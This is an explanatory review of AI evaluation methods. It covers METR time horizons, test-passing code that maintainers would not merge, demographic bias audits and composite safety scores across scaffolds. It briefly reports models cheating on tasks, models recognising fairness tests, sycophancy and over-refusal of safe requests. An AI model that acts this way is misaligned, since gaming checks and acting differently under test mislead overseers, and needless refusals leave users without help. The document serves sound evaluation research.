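Errors that grow with task length distort a long-run trend less than a short-run one. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks are overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those doublings is spurious, and the true doubling time is about 8% longer than the estimate. But if horizons appear to double four times over two years and one doubling is spurious, the doubling time changes from six months to eight. METR's note on limitations therefore defends the long-run trend, which was then one doubling every six to seven months, but includes a colleague's concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so errors in the estimates could distort that part of the trend.

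The treatment of cheating is a bigger problem because it mostly affects new models. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. That difference would appear at the end of the chart, where people look for signs of acceleration. The conclusion that horizons are getting longer is more secure, because even with every detected case of cheating counted as a failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about five times as long as the one METR had reported for GPT-5 the previous August.

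The trend also seems to hold for other kinds of work. METR found exponential growth in several other domains, but its horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A claim that agents can do "twelve-hour tasks" therefore needs to specify the kind of task.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.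 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

### Code that passes the tests but can't be merged

An agent that passes every test without cheating may still produce work that nobody would use. METR began studying this after two of its own results seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. But in a randomized trial, experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, including on many tasks of about that length.

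METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects. These changes had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found that none could be merged, meaning added to the project's shared code, without substantial further work.

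The two standards gave different results for only four of those 15 submissions, the ones that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work correctly. Submissions that failed the original tests had such quality problems about as often, which suggests that passing was weak evidence of quality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task. With a sample this small, finding that none of the four could be merged is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about 50%. The reviewers were also METR's researchers, not the people who run the projects.

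METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches were for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade solutions to real software issues. They covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

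The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The table compares success by the tests with success by the maintainers' judgment, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

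| Analysis | Tests higher by | Tests improve faster, per year, by |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for human patches | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn project only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx project only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The tests gave much higher success rates than maintainers did in every analysis. The gap also remained when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The evidence that agents improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard is much weaker, and METR treats it as only suggestive. The difference in improvement is clear without the adjustment but not with it, partly because the adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68, which makes every yearly gain 47% larger.

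The adjusted merge rate makes sense if maintainers reject good work for reasons of taste, or judge it differently from the colleagues who originally accepted it. A project that wants to know how many submissions it can use needs the unadjusted rate. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

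Changing the standard also affected comparisons between models. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, close to Claude Opus 4 with 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63, but the maintainers' reviews showed that its code quality was substantially worse. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 51 to 60, while the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. On many issues where the older model failed the tests, the newer one passed but wrote poor code. An auditor would report a solid improvement using the tests and almost none using the merge rate, and either way would miss that the remaining faults had become less serious.

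The study shows that the benchmark pass rate was a poor estimate of how often a project could use an agent's first submission, at least for models available in 2025. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have.

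Newer models still do worse when people judge open-ended work. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that top its own index of AI capabilities. Part of the gap may come from training, since developers can easily reward a model for passing automatic tests but have no similarly easy way to reward good judgment.

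## Can the direction of demographic bias depend on whether a model rates, ranks or allocates?

Auditors testing a model for demographic bias have to choose whether to have it rate applicants one at a time, rank several applicants, or divide money among them. If the direction of bias differs between these tasks, an auditor who uses only one could report that a model favors a group that it would penalize in practice.

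### Audits that change only a name

Many studies of biased decisions are *correspondence audits*, a method that comes from research on employers. The auditor makes copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the responses, so any consistent difference must come from the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which fictitious résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later study of about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

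Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 24,000 such pairs each and asked for a yes or no on whether to arrange a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points. These gaps come from a small share of the pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer about 94% of the time, and in the rest, it favored the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Since all the models answered the same question, the wording alone can't explain why they differ. But one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend, and a different question might have produced a different trend.

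Earlier audits of overlapping sets of models found bias in opposite directions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists six that presented one applicant at a time and asked for a rating or a decision. Two found that models favored women and minorities, and four found penalties. In another study, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred female names when choosing among job candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates individually. Results for India are also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

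### The same models, three tasks

Lukk tested whether the task could explain such disagreements. The benchmark contains 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 of these by hand, and each appears in eight versions, with names that signal one of four racial groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each set. The table compares each group with White claimants, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Positive numbers mean better treatment than White claimants received.

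| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Only Asian claimants had a clear advantage in one task and a clear penalty in the other. This reversal is a crossover, so no change of scale could remove it. Hispanic claimants may have had the same pattern, while Black claimants lost their advantage in rankings without becoming worse off than White claimants. The effects are small, since 0.067 positions is equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings. The figures are averages over 14 models, so they don't show that any particular model reversed.

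Lukk argues that design choices like these can explain the earlier disagreements. Such choices may explain some of them, but all six audits of single applicants used ratings or yes-or-no decisions, so a difference between rating and ranking can't be why those six disagreed with one another.

How the models divided the money depended heavily on how obvious the comparison was. In some sets, the appeals were identical except for the names. In others, Lukk disguised the comparison by giving each person a different story, and rotated the stories so that every racial group had each one equally often. When the comparison was obvious, the median model split the money equally in every set that varied race or gender. The clearest exception was Grok 4.20, which split it equally in about a third of the sets that varied race. When the comparison was disguised, the median model split the money equally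 in only 2% of the race sets and 28% of the gender sets. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102. In a set of four people, where an equal share is $2,500, a gap of $121 is about 5% of a share.

Some of the increase could be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences add to the total instead of canceling. A model that varies the amounts for reasons unrelated to names will usually have a gap by chance, unlike one that always splits equally. If those amounts had a standard deviation of $800, for example, the average amounts for 120 Black and 120 White claimants would typically differ by about $80 even if the model had no racial preference. Disguised sets in which all the names came from the same group would show how large the chance gap is.

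### The stated cause of need

The reason a person gave for needing money had a much more consistent effect than the person's name. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose hardship came from their own choice, such as quitting a job. They gave people who had made such a choice $691 more than people who had lost a job through drinking or had a similarly stigmatized problem. People with a stigmatized problem received $795 more if they had taken steps to correct it, although Grok 4.20's difference of $3,508 raises that average. All three differences had the same direction in ratings, rankings and allocations for every model, with one exception that was close to zero.

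Lukk describes these effects as roughly ten times the demographic ones, but they are 13 to 22 times the racial gap of $36 in obvious comparisons and 4 to 7 times the gap of $121 in disguised ones. The effects also come from sets of appeals that differed only in the cause of need. In a sample of disguised sets, the median model gave $165 more for an outside cause than for a person's own choice, not far above the $121 racial gap. Asking the models to consider who would benefit most raised that difference to $280, and asking who was most deserving raised it to $381. The direction of this effect is therefore well supported, but its size depends on how the auditor presents the appeals and words the instructions.

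### A test in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, they sent 40,726 requests to five models, none of which Lukk had tested. They gave each of twelve job applications, twelve credit files and twelve emergency-room cases the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four.

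The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three tasks and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. No comparison was significant after the correction. Their main test was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed from rating to ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which includes a reversal as large as Lukk's.

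A nonsignificant result can mean there is no effect or too few data to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a margin chosen beforehand. They took their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, from Lukk's results.

In hiring, ratings favored Black applicants by an estimated 0.047 points, and a difference larger than 0.084 points, only just inside the margin, could be ruled out. The estimated advantage in lending was 0.045 points, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.074 before correction, while in triage it was almost zero. The hiring and lending results look more like a smaller version of Lukk's rating advantage than like no advantage.

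For rankings in hiring, the first 150 disguised sets were too few to rule out a penalty of the published size. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets and could then rule out a difference larger than 0.052 positions. They make this claim only for hiring, because the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. The hiring comparison is also between Black and White applicants, whereas Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and no clear difference for Black ones.

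The researchers also planted disparities of known size, measured in standard deviations, in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted effect sizes, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smallest effects from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations, so this check provides little evidence that the analysis could detect an effect that small. However, the analysis is unlikely to have missed a large disparity in these rankings.

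The order of the applications seemed to matter at least as much as the names, though the data are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger. The first-listed applicant gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the disguised rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Both studies rotated the order, so this effect shouldn't produce a false racial gap in either. But an employer who lists applicants alphabetically would favor people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, which may be more common in some groups than in others.

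### Why a tie can't reveal a preference

When the applications in a set were identical except for names from different racial groups, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study tied all of them every time. They did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so they may have tied the applications just because the merits were the same. Lukk had suggested that equal treatment might be specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally when the cause of need varied. But unlike a hobby, the cause of need gives a reason to treat people differently.

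A tie also doesn't show that a model has no preference. Suppose that, if forced to choose between otherwise identical applicants, one model would pick the White applicant in 55 of 100 pairs and another would in 50. If the instructions allow ties, both models may tie every pair, and the auditor can't tell them apart. Ties are still good for applicants if the employer treats tied candidates equally. But an employer with a single vacancy has to break the tie, and the audit doesn't show how the model would break it.

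Forcing a choice doesn't solve the problem, because the order of the applicants can then determine the outcome. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models compare résumés that omitted names but contained other hints of the applicant's background. When the instructions allowed ties, seven models tied at least 94% of pairs. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first applicant, and the selection rates suggested severe discrimination, with a ratio of 0.39 relative to an Anglo comparator. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed, and the paper treats it as an artifact. The strong order effect makes that plausible, but the disappearance alone doesn't prove it, because ties would also hide a real preference.

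Models may also tie because they recognize the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request was for. In open answers, models described 89% of the obvious demographic comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. They said the same of 89% of the comparisons that varied only a hobby or neighborhood. Recognition and identical content occurred together, so the study can't separate their effects.

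The question format also affected whether models identified fairness tests. In open answers, they described only 2% of the disguised demographic comparisons as fairness tests, but they chose that description for 70% when it appeared in a list of options. They also chose it for 74% of disguised sets that contained no demographic comparison. An auditor who used only the list would conclude that models usually recognize the disguised tests, but the open answers contradict this.

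### How much of the reversal remains?

Vohra and Ravikiran's results are good evidence against a general rule that models favor minorities in ratings and penalize them in rankings, but they don't refute Lukk's finding about charitable aid. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of Lukk's appeals on their own five models, the estimates were 0.193 points in favor of Black claimants in ratings and 0.064 positions against Asian claimants in rankings. Both estimates point in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. This is weak evidence that the materials, rather than the newer models, explain the difference between the studies.

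Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the reversal might partly depend on forcing models to give a strict order, since they allowed ties and Lukk didn't. That explanation seems incomplete. Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants was larger in the disguised sets (0.075 positions) than in the obvious ones (0.050), although forcing an order should matter most when the appeals are identical. A few of Lukk's models tied claimants despite the instructions, but including those answers only changed the overall penalty from 0.067 to 0.065.

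The quality of the applications might matter more. Each of Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets mixed applications of four quality levels, whereas Lukk tried to make the stories interchangeable. A slight preference can change the order of two similar candidates, but it is unlikely to move a weak candidate above a strong one. The planted disparities don't address this, because they test whether the analysis can find a difference in the rankings, not whether a model's preference would produce one. A better test would use applications different enough to prevent automatic ties but close enough in quality for a name to change their order.

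### When ratings become selections

Ratings and rankings can favor different groups even when both come from the same scores. Suppose a model scores one applicant from group A and one from group B for each of ten jobs. For nine jobs, A gets 0.81 and B gets 0.80. For the tenth, A gets 0.10 and B gets 0.90. B has the higher average, 0.81 against 0.74, but an employer who hires the higher scorer each time will choose A for nine of the ten jobs, because the size of the gap between two applicants affects the average but not who is hired.

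Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, used scores from ten small or older open models to select applicants in simulated hiring rounds. The gap in average scores between two groups had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in their selection rates. They also tested a rank-based measure, which compares pairs of candidates, one from each group, and takes the share of pairs in which one group's candidate scores higher minus the share in which the other's does. Its correlation with the selection gap was 0.86, though some of that advantage is expected because selection also depends on rank.

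The average predicted selection much better in essay grading, where the correlation was 0.89. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference to the résumé scores being more skewed and having more extreme values. An auditor who has the individual scores can check this by simulating an employer's selections. The same simulation could help explain a reversal like Lukk's. If ordering claimants by their separate ratings produces the same penalty as the model's own rankings, the choice of statistic is enough to explain the reversal. If it doesn't, comparing people side by side probably changed how the model judged them.

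### Short tests and realistic writing

Bias can also appear when a model writes text without making a decision. Researchers often measure this with short tests, such as whether a model is more likely to continue "nurse is" with a female word or a male one. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared such tests with longer texts that people might request, and found that using the short tests to choose the model with the least bias in the longer texts worked no better than chance.

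In the 2025 version, Lum and colleagues asked models for bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. They applied the same three measures of gender bias to the short test and the longer texts: distance from an equal split, overall tilt toward men, and agreement with occupational stereotypes. Across seven models, the nine rank correlations between the short test and the longer texts averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The three kinds of longer text also correlated weakly with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

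With seven models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results can't exclude a moderate relationship. The models also came from only two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, and are now old. The study is a good reason not to assume that a short test will identify the least biased model for a particular use, but it is weaker evidence that such tests are always uninformative.

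*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that, even on the same short task, gender bias often looked larger when researchers counted words in generated text than when they used the model's probabilities for those words. One possible reason is that a model that always writes its most likely word will choose a slightly preferred word every time, which exaggerates the preference just as taking the mode of a judge's scores does.

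In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, a follow-up to Lum and colleagues' work, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained three speech models to choose stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers on a multiple-choice bias test. The models learned this test almost perfectly, but the behavior carried over only partly to a second multiple-choice test and inconsistently to career advice, therapy, interview screening and stories. After neutral training on one multiple-choice test, LLaMA-Omni, one of the three models, answered more than 70% of questions on the other with "None of the above", an option it had not been offered. A developer who checked whether training had removed a bias by using the same test as in training would have greatly overestimated the effect.

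*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven kinds of task and concluded that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious but reproduce them when it isn't. Its figures show large differences between tasks, but not always in that direction. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotyped option in 100% of the explicit decisions it answered, compared with 57% of sentence completions. The score excludes refusals, and the model refused 23% of the explicit decisions. Counting those refusals as unbiased answers would lower the 100% to about 77%, still well above the 57% for sentence completions.

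## Can one overall safety score stand for a model?

A model can treat social groups fairly and still flatter its users, so auditors usually test several behaviors. Many then average the results into a composite score that a buyer or regulator can read quickly. Anyone who relies on that score assumes that the model with the better average is also better for their purpose.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how much such an average can hide. A scaffold is code around a model that splits up a task, routes the pieces or calls the model repeatedly. Gringras sent the same test items to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds:

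- ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the item into sub-questions, answer each one separately and combine the answers.

The four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and refusal, where a model should answer safe requests and decline unsafe ones. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis, and later added the sycophancy benchmark and one model. The analysis covered 60,112 scored outputs.

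### What the average hid

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe when Gringras called the models directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. An equivalence test ruled out an average change of more than 2 percentage points for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Changes on individual benchmarks differ from these averages. The table shows them in percentage points, relative to direct calls.

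| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusal | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All items | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because a large loss on one benchmark and gains on two others nearly cancel. The overall figures also depend on how many items each benchmark happens to contain. If the four benchmarks counted equally, the loss from map-reduce would be 5.2 points instead of 7.3, and other weights could give any result from a loss of 19 points to a gain of nearly 7.

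Even a single benchmark can combine opposite changes. Some BBQ passages give the answer to the question, and others leave it open, so the right answer is "unknown". With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the open passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that give the answer. The critic, which was instructed to look for bias, probably made the models reluctant to repeat what the passage said. This reluctance is a fault, but few people would call it social bias. The gain on refusal under map-reduce is also mixed. GPT-5.2 refused fewer safe requests (37.1% instead of 57.1%), but Llama 4 refused fewer unsafe ones (83.2% instead of 94.4%).

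Pooling hid the largest differences between models on the sycophancy items. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
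| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce has a large effect on sycophancy in Opus and Llama 4, in opposite directions. An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that it has no effect. Opus also drops from first place to third in the ranking.

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, is missing from the table because an older version of Gemini had produced its sycophancy answers, and Gringras discarded them. Their absence distorts the overall ranking, because sycophancy is the benchmark with by far the lowest scores and only Gemini's average leaves it out. With direct calls, Gemini has the highest safety rate of the six models, at 89.6%, and Opus is second at 85.2%. If Opus's average also left out sycophancy, its rate would be about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

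### Multiple choice or free answers

Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to come from the answer format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the options when it split up a question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started with options, and found options in only 8 of the 423 sub-questions. Adding the options to every sub-question recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models on a sample of 200 items, but none for Llama 4. Running these tests through this scaffold will lower the scores, but the drop doesn't mean that the models' conduct became that much less safe.

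Gringras then compared the formats directly by having five models answer 220 items both as multiple-choice questions and in their own words. The comparison included two sets of questions unrelated to safety, one on facts about AI and one from the exam benchmark MMLU.

| Items | Multiple choice | Free answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
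| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| Exam questions | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

These differences reflect a change of scorer as well as a change of format. A program compared each multiple-choice answer with the key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the free answers, using separate instructions for each benchmark. Suppose a model picks the option that agrees with the user and, when it answers freely, writes a hedged paragraph that also favors the user's view. The program will count the first answer as sycophantic, but the judge may not count the second.

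The lower scores for free answers to exam questions show that the judge wasn't lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about exam questions. Some of the exam questions also made little sense without their options, and removing three of them cut the difference in direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0. Having people score both kinds of answer by the same rules would help separate the two causes. Gringras therefore treats the figures as differences between whole testing procedures.

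For social bias, the direction of the difference is better established than its size. All five models scored higher with free answers, by 3.3 to 9.2 points. But *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the first version of the study, reported an average difference of 16.2 points, more than three times the current average.

The format can also change which model looks best. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in free answers. With only 70 items, this reversal is tentative. Llama 4 came last in both formats.

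Researchers had already run into this problem when testing models' political opinions. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave substantially different answers to the Political Compass Test when they could respond freely than when they were forced to pick an option. Gringras cites two safety studies from the same year. One found a large gap between multiple-choice and free answers, and the other found that multiple-choice results correlated with the safety of generated text. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be right because a format can shift every model's rate and still leave the models in roughly the same order.

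The scorer also mattered within a single format. Gringras rescored the refusal answers by keyword matching, which agreed poorly with the judge (kappa 0.35). Both methods showed that map-reduce reduced refusals of safe requests, by 15.3 points with keyword matching and 13.7 with the judge. Keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated the other four exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek appeared to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests with keyword matching, but 3.6 points stricter with the judge. The share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% with keyword matching to 4.4% with the judge. Keyword matching tended to mistake a long explanation of a refusal for partial compliance.

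### Would the ranking repeat on other benchmarks?

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on each of two benchmarks. A third benchmark of the same general kind would probably favor A as well. If A instead wins by 10 points on one and loses by 10 on the other, the averages are equal and the third benchmark could favor either model. *Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational and psychological testing, puts a number on this difference. It divides the variation in scores into differences between models that persist across test conditions and differences that depend on the conditions. For an audit with *s* scaffolds and *b* benchmarks,

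G = *M* / (*M* + *MS*/*s* + *MB*/*b* + *R*/(*s* × *b*)).

*M* is the variance of the models' underlying overall levels. *MS* and *MB* measure how much the models' relative positions shift from one scaffold or benchmark to another, and *R* is the remaining variation. If one benchmark is harder for every model by the same amount, G doesn't change, because the models stay in the same order. A G of 1 means the composite ranks models as they would rank over all similar conditions, and a G of 0 means it carries no information about that ranking. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives 0.70 as the usual standard for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals.

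Gringras calculated a G of 0.251 for the five models with complete data. The estimate of *M* implies that the models' underlying safety rates have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a typical error of about 4.5 points in each model's composite. The error arises mainly because models do better on some benchmarks than on others. Extending the audit to 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to only about 0.51.

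The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be worthless or very good. Gringras computed the interval by bootstrap, redrawing the five models with repeats allowed, so a typical redraw contains only three or four different models. The first version of the study reported a G of exactly 0, and the post concluded that no composite safety index from these data had any reliability. The October version rightly drops that claim, since the interval shows that five models are too few to tell whether the composite is reliable. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark moves the estimate to 0.58 and hardly changes the interval. The interval also applies only to this mix of benchmarks, because Gringras did not redraw the benchmarks.

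Such wide intervals are normal when a study has few examples of something. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language models as judges, simulated ratings from three judge models. The estimated variance in strictness between the judges was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The tutorial also shows that repeating the same test helps less than varying the prompts and judges. Running one judge with one prompt five times raised G from 0.74 to 0.78, but four calls spread over two prompts and two judges raised it to 0.88.

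A low G can also mean that the models hardly differ. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* reports a G of 0.60 for one safety measure on which nearly every model scored close to the maximum, and attributes the low value to small differences between models rather than to disagreement among raters. If Gringras had included a model with no safety training, G would probably have been higher, but the composite would not have separated the other five any better.

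Gringras concludes that the interval is too wide to support using a single composite to decide whether to deploy a model. That is reasonable, but G measures how reliably scores rank models, and a deployment decision usually compares one model with a fixed standard. For that purpose, Kishore recommends a *dependability coefficient*, which also counts differences in difficulty between conditions as error and so can't be higher than G. A regulator could avoid much of this error by fixing the benchmarks in advance and setting the standard for those benchmarks. Each model's particular strengths on them would then count as part of what the score measures rather than as error. In the tutorial's example, treating the judges as fixed raised G from 0.93 to 0.98. However, passing a standard set for fixed benchmarks would be weak evidence of how the model would do on any other benchmark.

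### How much do the weights matter?

Changing the weights, like changing the mix of requests, can reorder two models only if each does better on a different benchmark. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six capability benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Rankings of a few models are often more stable than first place among thousands of closely spaced ones. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online store, recalculated its scores for seven models under three weightings. The top four and the last place never changed, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted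 for more.

Decisions about what goes into the average can matter more than the weights. Two of the leaderboard's benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.96, so including both gives nearly double weight to the same ability. When Sha and Zhao removed one of them, the ranking stayed mostly the same (Kendall's tau 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth. When they kept only four of the six benchmarks, tau ranged from 0.764 to 0.943, depending on which four. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing the mix of test items moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. In *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take part in behavioral experiments, four sets of weights gave the same ranking, but second to fourth place depended on how the average treated sessions that couldn't be measured.

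A composite score represents its components poorly when they are negatively correlated. If two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of *r*, their equally weighted average has a correlation of √((1 + *r*)/2) with each. Sha and Zhao prove that, among positive weights, equal weights maximize the lower of the composite's two correlations. When *r* is 0.96, the average has a correlation of 0.99 with each set, so it represents both almost fully. When *r* is −0.64, the value they found between a mathematics and a reasoning benchmark among 188 well-known models, that correlation is only 0.42.

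The same limit could affect safety scores. In the over-refusal tests by Cui and colleagues, models that refused more toxic prompts tended to answer fewer safe ones, with a rank correlation of −0.89 between the two desirable behaviors. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, an equal average of the two would have a correlation of only about 0.23 with either.

### The case for a composite

Someone who can deploy only one model has to weigh the candidates' faults against each other, with or without a formula. Publishing the weights used in an overall score at least lets other people see and dispute that judgment.

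There is also a statistical argument for drawing an audit's tasks from several benchmarks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. For nine of them, they projected how reliably an audit could rank models over a wide range of tasks. With the number of tasks fixed, the projected reliability was 0.44 when every task came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the tasks were spread over all nine. In the formula for G, the *MB*/*b* term shrinks as the number of benchmarks, *b*, increases, but not as more tasks are added from the same benchmark.

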